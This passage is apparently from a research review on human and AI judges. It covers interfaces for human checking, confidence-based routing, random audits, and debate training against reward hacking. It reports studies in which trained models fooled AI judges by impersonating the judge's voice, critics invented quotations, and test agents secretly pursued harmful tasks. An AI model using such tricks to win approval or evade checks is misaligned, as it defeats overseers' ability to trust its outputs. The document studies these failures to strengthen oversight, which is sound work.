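Kong and colleagues applied the model to existing data in which people answered multiple-choice questions, saw an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent. The estimated overlap was small, about 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely. People gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would. At that level of trust, according to the formula, the AI would do harm only if the overlap reached about 86 percent, so double-counting was not the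 main problem here.

The main problem was that people trusted the stronger model, GPT-4o, too little. They scored 85.1 percent with its help, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4 percent. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked the likelier answer whenever the person and the AI disagreed, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. The rule was 2.6 points more accurate than the real participants with GPT-4o, but 1.4 points less accurate with Llama. Participants could judge the content of Llama's answers, which the rule didn't take into account, and that judgment seems to have helped more than better-calibrated trust.

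Overlap is probably greater when a person and an AI check the same document. Showing the person quotations could increase it further, because she then relies on sources the AI selected. Quotations may make her verdict more accurate, but they also make her agreement with the AI weaker evidence that the AI is right. If a second opinion has to be independent, it should come from someone who has searched separately. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, MIT's announcement (Zewe, 2026), gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI's agreement as proof that her mistaken diagnosis is correct. The interface could show her the AI's uncertainty and prompt her to consult other sources.

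### An order of display, and how to test it

Taken together, these results favour showing evidence before conclusions, in roughly this order:

1. The judge reads the question, the answer and any original documents, then records a verdict or "can't tell".
2. The assistant shows search results and quotations with links to their sources, including any that point the other way.
3. If the judge can't see why a quotation matters, the assistant explains it in specific claims that she can check.
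4. The judge records her verdict again. Only then does the AI's verdict appear, with its confidence, if it appears at all.

If the AI disagrees with the recorded verdict, that is a reason to check again or bring in a second judge. The first two steps have some direct experimental support. The other two are inferred from the harm caused by showing people verdicts earlier, and none of these experiments tested the whole sequence.

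A test would assign judges at random to four groups: one works unaided, one sees only search results and quotations, one follows the sequence, and one sees everything at once. The sequence group's verdicts at each stage would show which step changed people's minds and whether it corrected more answers than it spoiled. Every group would have equal time and tools, and its accuracy would be compared with the AI's own on the same cases.

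The test has to be large enough to include many cases that the AI gets wrong. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 61 to 51 percent on those cases, each group needs about 380 judgments of them, and more if the same people judge many cases. If the AI is wrong 12 percent of the time, getting that many from a random selection of cases would take about 3,200 judgments per group. Fewer are needed if the test includes extra cases that the AI is known to get wrong and the totals are adjusted afterwards. But judges who see an unusual number of mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so some of them should see mistakes at the normal rate. The test should also be repeated after the judges have had a few weeks of practice, since a display that helps beginners may no longer help them by then.

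## Deciding which cases a person should judge

In the arrangements described so far, a person judges every case. Routing sends some cases to people and accepts the AI's verdict on the rest. Suppose a plant operator has 1,000 safety calculations like the pump solution, an AI rater that gives a verdict on each, and enough engineers to check 150 of them. The operator wants the engineers to check the calculations that they would judge better than the AI.

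The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The operator gets a confidence score for each AI verdict, either by asking the AI how sure it is or by running it several times and counting how many runs agree.
2. On cases with known answers, the operator compares the scores with the results and rescales them. If verdicts with a score of 90 percent turn out to be right 75 percent of the time, 90 becomes 75.
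3. The operator tries different thresholds on the known cases and keeps the one that gives the most right verdicts overall.
4. On new cases, the AI's verdict stands if its score is above the threshold. A person judges the rest.

Another version compares the AI's confidence with the person's and uses the more confident verdict. This may raise accuracy but saves no work, because a person has to judge every case first.

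### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if, for example, verdicts with a score of 70 percent are right 70 percent of the time. It discriminates if right verdicts tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Routing cases to a person requires a score that discriminates, and even a perfectly calibrated score may not discriminate.

Suppose two AI raters, A and B, are each right on 70 of 100 cases, and engineers are right on 60 percent of any group of these cases. Rater A gives every verdict a score of 70 percent, while rater B gives two different scores. A's scores are perfectly calibrated, but because they are all the same, the operator can only send the engineers every case, which gives 60 right answers, or none, which gives 70.

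| Rater B's score (%) | Verdicts | Right | Actually right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | 54 | 90 |
| 85 | 40 | 16 | 40 |

Rater B is badly overconfident, but if the engineers judge the 40 cases B scored lower, they get 24 right instead of B's 16, and the total correct rises to 78. Rescaling B's scores from 95 to 90 and from 85 to 40 can fix their calibration. Rescaling can't help A, because A's scores are no guide to which verdicts are right.

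A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Rater A's AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random scores, and rater B's is about 0.79.

Even good discrimination isn't sufficient, because the cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too. If the engineers got only 14 of those 40 cases right, routing would lower the total to 68. In general,

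gain over the AI alone = s × (h − a)

where s is the share of cases that go to people, and h and a are the accuracy of people and of the AI on those cases.

### Four more right answers out of 952

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried routing on 1,586 questions from eight sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long stories, puzzles and deception by AI. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three people recruited online answered it too. The team used 40 percent of the questions to rescale the scores and choose thresholds, then tested routing on the other 952.

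The AI's most common answer was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions, and people's majority answer was right on 49.9 percent. The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent, four more right answers than the AI alone, three of them on fact-finding questions. The team estimates that a study of this size had about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain could easily be luck.

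People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions, or 8.9 percent, so even a perfect choice of which questions to send to people would have produced only 77.8 percent accuracy. The routing rule sent people 9 of those 85 questions. The AI's average confidence shows why the rule missed the other 76.

| Who was right | Questions | Average AI confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77 |
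| Only people | 85 | 65 |
| Neither | 211 | 52 |

The AI was least confident on questions that nobody got right, so the questions with low scores were mostly ones people couldn't help with. Even the best threshold the team could find using the test answers would have given only 69.5 percent.

On the three sets of transcripts that tested for deception, the AUROC was about 0.5. The AI was right about 77 percent of the time, but its confidence did not indicate which answers were right, and rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix that. The gap is serious because these transcripts made up less than a fifth of the test questions but a third of the 85 that only people got right. In one set, people noticed an AI tutor working to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links.

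Two features of the study make its figures less certain. The instructions let people use the web and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so they weren't strictly unaided, and some of their mistakes may have come from an AI. The study also uses SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which AI agents may be secretly pursuing a harmful task. Its labels count an agent as deceptive only if the secret task succeeded, so a judge who noticed a failed attempt could be marked wrong.

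### Help on the doubtful questions

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. The test set included 122 of these questions. One kind, top-answer assistance, showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 percent.

Most of this gain came from questions the AI itself had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The paper describes this as over-reliance, since people still adopted a suggestion 61 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. But their correction rate didn't fall, so the suggestions seem to have done little harm on these questions. The suggestions also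 made little difference to majority votes, whose accuracy rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, a gain of four questions. Routing with judges who had help gave the same 69.3 percent as routing with judges who had none.

Subtask delegation combines decomposition with routing. The AI splits a question into an average of nine parts, answers each part and rates its confidence in each answer. A person answers the parts where the AI's confidence is below 80 percent, which make up about a fifth of the total, and the AI combines all the answers into one.

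| Type of question | Questions | Right, people unaided | Right, subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Deception, three sets | 17 | 9 | 0 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. A fact-finding question often consists of several lookups that people can do separately. On the stories, the AI answered nearly every part itself and the result was as accurate as the AI alone, so people probably contributed little to that gain. The science questions required people to combine several constraints at once. On some, the AI answered every part with high confidence, but the combined answer was wrong.

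The failure on deception came from how GPT-5-mini split the task. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the judge's task into ten questions about gardening topics such as weeds and groundcover. The judge only needed to decide whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and none of the questions covered that.

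### When people and the AI are equally accurate

In that study, the AI was 19 points more accurate than people, so routing cases to people could improve accuracy only a little. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which people and AI were closer in accuracy. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For example, people decided whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. The researchers used the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

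People were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3 percent. They made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0 percent. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of the items (the opportunity in giving cases to a person) and wrong where Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent (the risk). With Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet, the same method would have given 76.6 percent.

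People were also better partners for an AI than another AI. On the test items, always choosing the correct answer when either Sonnet or Gemini had it would have given 74.9 percent accuracy, compared with 78 to 79 percent when choosing the same way between either model and people. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

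These figures describe tasks that are hard for AI, because Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent. They rejected several others because AI made almost no errors to correct. On one test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for instance, the model scored 95.8 percent. The opportunity to correct AI in ordinary work could be much smaller.

### Help that removed the corrections

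The team tested new versions of both kinds of help. In the first, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. In the second, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, repeating the process if necessary.

| | Accuracy, unaided → helped (%) | Correction rate, unaided → helped (%) | Change where the AI was right (points) |
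|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5 → 61.7 | 36.7 → 20.6 | +7.3 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5 → 64.5 | 36.2 → 21.8 | +11.5 |

With the three answers, people's overall accuracy barely changed. They gave about 190 more right verdicts on items that Sonnet had got right, but about 220 fewer on items that it had got wrong, so they corrected over two-fifths fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

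When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on a deception dataset and 16 percent on a dataset about choosing between two replies. The reasons given with the candidates may have persuaded them. Xu and colleagues had suspected that people favour the first suggestion they see, but the random order should have prevented that. When the work was split into subtasks, people often had little left to judge. On questions about different cultures, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the parts.

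One item shows how this interferes with routing. A trading agent bought shares after insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. The reference answer was that the report wasn't deceptive, and all three unaided people agreed. The three people who saw Sonnet's candidates all called it deceptive, two with 50 percent confidence and one with 25. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send this item to a person, but that person would have reached the right verdict only without help.

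Shi and colleagues give several reasons for caution. They collected the unaided and helped judgments in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the comparisons are observational. Neither assistant could search the web, although the AI answers used for comparison were produced with web search on two of the datasets. This may help explain why Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on fact-finding questions. Sonnet produced one kind of help and Gemini the other, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Still, the correction rate fell by about 15 points with both, so the drop probably isn't specific to either model.

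Small technical choices can also distort such a comparison. On the questions about cultures, the team's software discarded 26 percent of the unaided ratings because of their formatting, but almost none of the ratings from people who worked with subtasks. Until the team corrected this error, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset.

### How little routing recovered

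Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, rescaling method and pairing of people with AI. For each combination, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it would on new items. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of people alone or AI alone.

A few rules helped. One used people's verdict when unaided people agreed with one another more than Sonnet's repeated answers agreed. Across all 3,163 test items, it raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0 percent to 67.9 percent, which was statistically significant but a small part of the possible 12-point gain. Other rules rarely switched between people and the AI. With Gemini, one rule always chose the AI and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

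The scores partly separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. But routing also depends on whether a person would do better, which the scores don't predict. The team therefore tried routing by the content of the question instead. They gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules based on the patterns in the earlier study, such as sending simple factual lookups to people. This router was about one point less accurate than the AI alone on average, a difference that could be chance. It did better than the AI on deception but worse on questions about cultures, so the old patterns didn't carry over well to new tasks.

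Giving people help before routing either had no effect on the combined system's accuracy or lowered it slightly. Help had raised people's accuracy mainly on items the AI got right, where the router usually kept the AI's answer anyway. But people with help also corrected fewer of the AI's errors, and routing did not make up for this. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate when people had seen the three candidates.

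### Why fact-checking was different

Routing worked in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. The AI had low confidence on about 15 percent of the sentences, and people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on those.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, the low-confidence questions were 12.8 percent of the test set, a similar share. People's majority answer was right on only 35.2 percent of them and the AI's on 37.7 percent, so sending them all to people would have lowered total accuracy by 0.3 points. The AI did badly on low-confidence cases in both studies, but people's accuracy held up on those cases only in fact-checking, perhaps because anyone can look up a disputed fact, while few people can answer a graduate-level chemistry question.

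One threshold is also more likely to work when all the cases come from a single task. When Sonnet's repeated answers were split, people were right more often than Sonnet in disagreements about cultures (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right more often in those about reasoning puzzles (17 to 11). The same low score was therefore a good reason to ask a person about cultures but a poor reason to ask one about the puzzles. Rescaling confidence on a mixture of tasks can hide such differences. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 4 and 9 points overall, but the gap within individual datasets stayed at 14 to 18 points.

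An operator who wants to route cases should therefore begin with a trial on similar cases whose correct answers are known. Engineers judge them without help, and the operator compares their accuracy with the AI's at each level of confidence. If people do no better than the AI at any level, a confidence threshold won't help. The number of cases matters too. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), one AI judge passes doubtful cases to another. Choosing the threshold with 384 labelled cases instead of 96 cut the share passed on from 32 to 13 percent and the risk of error from 5.2 to 2.9 percent.

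### Errors the AI is sure about

A confidence threshold never sends a person the errors that the AI makes with high confidence. In the fact-checking study, routing improved the overall result, but more than half of the AI's errors never reached a person. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and about 125 of those errors were above the threshold.

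People could have caught some of these errors. On the household robot tasks, Sonnet's repeated answers were unanimous but wrong on 39 unsafe instructions that people correctly refused, and the router kept Sonnet's answer every time. Training makes such errors more worrying, because a model whose verdicts are consistently wrong in one area will also be consistently confident there.

Asking a second AI helps only partly, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) counts how often other judges repeat one AI judge's confident errors, and its subtitle describes the judges as "Wrong in the Same Places". Sonnet's and Gemini's errors also overlapped more with each other than with people's.

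The more dependable remedy is to have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts. Suppose the plant's AI rater is confident about 850 of the 1,000 calculations. The engineers check the other 150 and find 60 wrong verdicts. They also check a random 100 of the 850 and find 8 wrong verdicts. That suggests about 68 of the 850 are wrong, though with a sample of this size the true number could be from about 30 to 130. Without the random sample, the operator would have no estimate of how many confident verdicts are wrong.

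The operator has to combine the two results carefully. The engineers found 68 errors in 250 checks, which is 27 percent, but the AI's error rate over all 1,000 calculations is closer to 13 percent:

(60 + 68) / 1,000 = 0.128

The simple percentage is too high because the engineers checked every doubtful verdict but only some of the confident ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) likewise argues that auditors can use confidence to concentrate on doubtful cases, but their estimate has to account for how many doubtful and confident cases there are and how they chose which ones to check.

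Random checks also have to continue after the trial. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an AI judge's error rate can depend on the work it is judging, so a rate measured on one AI agent may not hold for another. In simulations for *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), several AI judges failed together on about 8 percent of the cases. The estimates remained valid because they relied on randomly chosen human checks. Worse AI judges only made them less precise for the same number of checks.

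A random sample shows roughly how many confident errors the AI makes, but engineers can correct only the errors they find in it. In the example, they can correct the 8 wrong verdicts they found, but about 60 others remain uncorrected. If the 8 have something in common, such as a shared power supply, the operator can then send every calculation with that feature to an engineer, however confident the AI is.

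The estimate's accuracy also depends on the people who check the sample. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people reached the right answer on little more than a third of the items that Sonnet got wrong, so similar judges would miss most of the AI's errors and also mark some correct answers as wrong. The most experienced engineers should therefore check the random sample, with more time per case than usual, and record their verdicts before they see the AI's.

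## Using the verdicts to train a model

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, the model learns to repeat any mistake that she regularly approves.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model writes three kinds of answer. The judge approves right answers 80 percent of the time and plainly wrong ones 30 percent of the time. She approves a third kind, wrong answers that confidently cite an engineering standard, 95 percent of the time. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. (Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they push in the same direction.)

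| Rounds of training | Right (%) | Plainly wrong (%) | Wrong, citing a standard (%) | Approved by the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 63 |
| 3 | 85 | 3 | 12 | 80 |
| 10 | 68 | 0 | 32 | 85 |
| 20 | 28 | 0 | 72 | 91 |

Accuracy improves at first, because training mostly removes the plainly wrong answers. It then collapses while the approval rate keeps rising, so someone who watched only the approvals would think all twenty rounds had gone well.

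This is judge hacking, in which a trained model exploits a judge's systematic errors to win approval for wrong answers. The damage in the example occurs because the judge approves one kind of wrong answer more often than right answers, even though the judge never gets worse. If a critic's objections cut the approval rate for that kind of wrong answer from 95 to 70 percent, more than 99 percent of answers would be right after twenty rounds. Rejecting some right answers does less harm, provided the judge still approves right answers more often than any kind of wrong answer.

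Help for the judge is therefore most valuable for training when it prevents wrong approvals. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs of models where a critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. They didn't train a model on these verdicts.

### Convincing answers and checkable answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people approved more of a model's wrong answers after it had trained on human feedback. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that such training can reward convincing but factually wrong answers. The 2024 study remains important because its judges were people, whereas most later training experiments use stand-in judges.

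*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tried to use the same pressure to make solutions more legible. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly trains a "prover" to write solutions that a small "verifier" model can evaluate, in the hope that people will also find them easier to check. A prover trained this way might state on a separate line that it assumes the pumps fail independently, where the engineer would notice it. But the method aims for legible reasoning, not true conclusions, as Elasky's team point out, so a clear solution can still start from a false assumption.

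*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters themselves. It claimed the first evidence that this training makes judges more accurate, after earlier attempts had found no significant improvement. Its debaters argued about QuALITY stories, and each had to defend a wrong answer half the time. That design can show whether training debaters helps a judge choose between two given answers, but not whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own, as the 2018 proposal promised.

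### An author, a critic and a weaker judge

The 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that promise directly, without human judges. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they expect AI judges to supply most rewards because people can't read fast enough. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, and training needs verdicts on huge numbers of attempts. In this arrangement, people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

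The team tried to improve reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which rewards a model according to an AI judge's verdicts. The model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The team had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

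Each debate went as follows.

1. The author, Alice, worked on the problem in private and then showed a solution.
2. The critic, Bob, read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Longer critiques lost reward.
3. The judge read both and decided, eight separate times, whether Alice's final answer was right.
4. Alice's reward was the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

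One model played both roles and learned from both. In the baseline, the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique. A third version did not use the judge. It rewarded Alice whenever her answer matched the true one, which gives an approximate upper limit for the other two.

To detect judge hacking, the team needed a measure that doesn't improve when the judge simply approves more. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

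MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the judge approves, and TN and FN count the wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and a judge approves 630 of those and 90 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If it later approves 690 right answers and 240 wrong ones, Alice's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.33.

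### What the critic prevented

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new questions (%) | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 | Held |
| True answers | 77.3 | Held |

Accuracy was 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the true answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without the true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it and then declines.

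In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training. She also declared some problems flawed and used an authoritative tone. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic in the game, Alice still took shortcuts, but she didn't learn to impersonate the judge or Bob, and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

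Fooling the judge also seems easier to learn than mathematics. When the team trained on only a fifth of the questions, the model rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new questions, while the one rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward. This is probably because a judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it on many others.

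The figures are less precise than they look. The team puts the chance that debate's peak is really higher at 99.9 percent, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. The upper limit comes from a single training run. Debate would have closed 57 percent of the gap if that limit were one point lower, and 37 percent if it were one point higher.

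Some or all of the critic's apparent benefit might also come from slower training, which could delay judge hacking by itself. To keep the two-player game stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. A baseline with the same slow schedule would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

Two other remedies led to faster hacking than the baseline. One showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, and the other had Alice write short, numbered steps, which also lowered her peak accuracy. This result is compatible with the evidence that people can benefit from checking parts, because a format that helps a judge read one answer may not protect the judge once a model trains against it. Using a fixed critic that didn't learn alongside Alice gave results similar to the baseline or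 worse.

The evidence on this last point conflicts. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the one that scored best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting better critiques added little. This method may underestimate what a trained critic learns to do, because training can teach a model new behaviour, while selection can find only what the model already sometimes produces.

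### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge's errors. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

Bob's instructions told him to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but he earned reward only when the judge rejected Alice, and even with the limit, he rarely conceded by the end. He found steps that Alice had skipped and claims that she hadn't justified. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. A version of Bob with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

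Reward also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. Alice followed it at first, then learned to ignore it and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The team calls this a relatively mild test. A model that follows an instruction to be wrong is easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive on its own.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and emphasised the opposite conclusion. Their author also became more accurate, but their critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. In the longer version of their debate, the critic first agreed with the author and then attacked in its final turn, when the author could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

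| | Gemini experiment (Kenton's team) | Qwen experiment (Wells's team) |
|---|---|---|
| Author and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B, limited to 768 tokens of reasoning |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Questions | Hard for the author at the start | Largely within the author's ability |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Author's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
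| Judge's verdicts | Stayed about as reliable | Became less reliable |

The limit on critiques is the most plausible explanation for the different verdicts, because the judge failed when Kenton's team removed their limit. The strength of the judge probably also matters. When the team weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations and accuse Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him.

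The difficulty of the questions could also contribute. If the author is nearly always right, an honest critic has almost no errors to find and can win only by making something up. Kenton and colleagues point to this difference and say it probably led Wells's team to weaken their model artificially by restricting its reasoning. Having the last word can't explain the disagreement alone, since the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment. The explanation remains a guess because nobody has varied these features one at a time and Wells's team showed only one run of each version.

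The author improved in each of the experiments. In the Qwen experiment it improved even as the judge became harsher, which fits the invented example. If an unfair critic persuades the judge to reject most right answers and nearly all wrong ones, right answers still get more reward on average, so training still favours them.

This is why Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if Bob lies. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt, and after training they keep only Alice's first answer. They acknowledge that a word limit strict enough to stop Bob from overwhelming the judge may also stop him from explaining a subtle error, which the judge could then approve.

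The judge's response to true criticism may hold Bob back more than any difficulty in recognizing errors. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the true labels, and he learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. He improved only slowly when his reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was erratic or stuck to its first opinion. Elasky's team similarly found that a critic helps only a judge who tests its objections.

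Replies helped the weakened judge. Its reliability fell fastest with no critic, fell more slowly with a critic, and held up best when Alice could answer Bob. Accuracy on new questions followed the same order and, with the reply, nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. The replies were unimpressive, full of capital letters and accusations. Adding a reply didn't help the normal judge, as in the untrained debates that Elasky's team studied.

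### Whether several judges are harder to fool

The same judge gave all eight verdicts on each of Alice's solutions. Averaging them reduces random variation but leaves the judge's consistent mistakes, which are the kind a model can learn to exploit in training. Using several different judges seems like the natural remedy, since a trick that fools one may fail on another.

How much a jury adds depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the averaged error for K judges as

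ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. K independent judges would have a variance of ε(1 − ε) / K, so a jury is worth

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model, and at 0.66 to 0.71 for copies of a MiniMax model. At a correlation of 0.95, eight votes are worth 1.05 independent ones. At 0.7, they are worth about 1.4.

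Different models do better, but in one set of judges examined in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation between them was still 0.24. Eight such judges are worth about three independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1 / 0.24, or about four.

It's hard to predict which judges will differ. Both of these papers found that choosing models from different developers doesn't reliably make their errors independent. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gave correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so the second copy added only about a tenth as much as an independent judge would. Judges that share a weakness can outvote those that don't have it. On RewardBench, a public test of AI judges, the majority was wrong on 319 items, and removing one cluster of similar judges made the majority correct on 150 of them. In *SLMJury*, the best of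 ten three-judge panels was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

A more capable judge isn't automatically safer either. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) examines a defence in which the judge has to solve the task itself before assessing another answer. On one programming task, the more expensive of two judges found a correct solution in one of three attempts, and it praised a bug because its own solutions contained versions of the same misconception. The cheaper judge solved the task every time and wasn't fooled. The defence backfired on another task, which neither judge could solve. Testing whether a judge could do the tasks cost a few pence, so it is an easy precaution before using that judge's verdicts as a reward.

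The case for a varied jury therefore holds only if someone has measured how much the judges' errors differ. A developer can run candidate judges on answers with known labels, count how often each pair approves the same wrong answers, and choose a group with little overlap. Training will reward errors that the whole group accepts, so the judges' errors may overlap more on the trained model's answers than in the test.

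Keeping one good judge out of the reward can reveal whether a model is hacking the judges used to train it. If the training judges' scores rise while the excluded judge's scores fall, the model probably is. For tasks that have no true answers to check against, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge as the excluded one, though it could share the training judges' mistakes.

Developers can also vary what a single judge looks for. In a September 2026 post, Scale Labs describes models that learned to exploit a judge that used a written list of criteria, so the judge's scores rose as the true quality of the models' output fell. Scale Labs' remedy borrows from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

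### When the AI outgrows its judge

The Gemini experiment provides little evidence about large differences in ability between author and judge. The judge, working alone, solved 67 percent of the new questions, while the author trained with debate started slightly below the judge and peaked at 75 percent. The two models also had similar designs and training data, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a person judging a far more capable AI might fail in different ways.

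Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens between an overseer and the system it oversees. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and wargames. They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points in eleven games. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, oversight at a given gap succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, but it succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

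Engels's team were interested in nested oversight, where a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Smaller increases in strength make each step more reliable, but they require more steps, and any of them can fail. This tradeoff remains even though debate did better than the other games.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate training. The paper comes from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. They argue that debate would make training reward the behaviour that developers want if three further conditions held:

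- training explores widely enough to find the behaviour that earns the most reward;
- someone has solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate;
- the human judgments on which the process rests are good.

Elasky and colleagues add that the argument also assumes that training converges, meaning that it settles on good strategies for both debaters.

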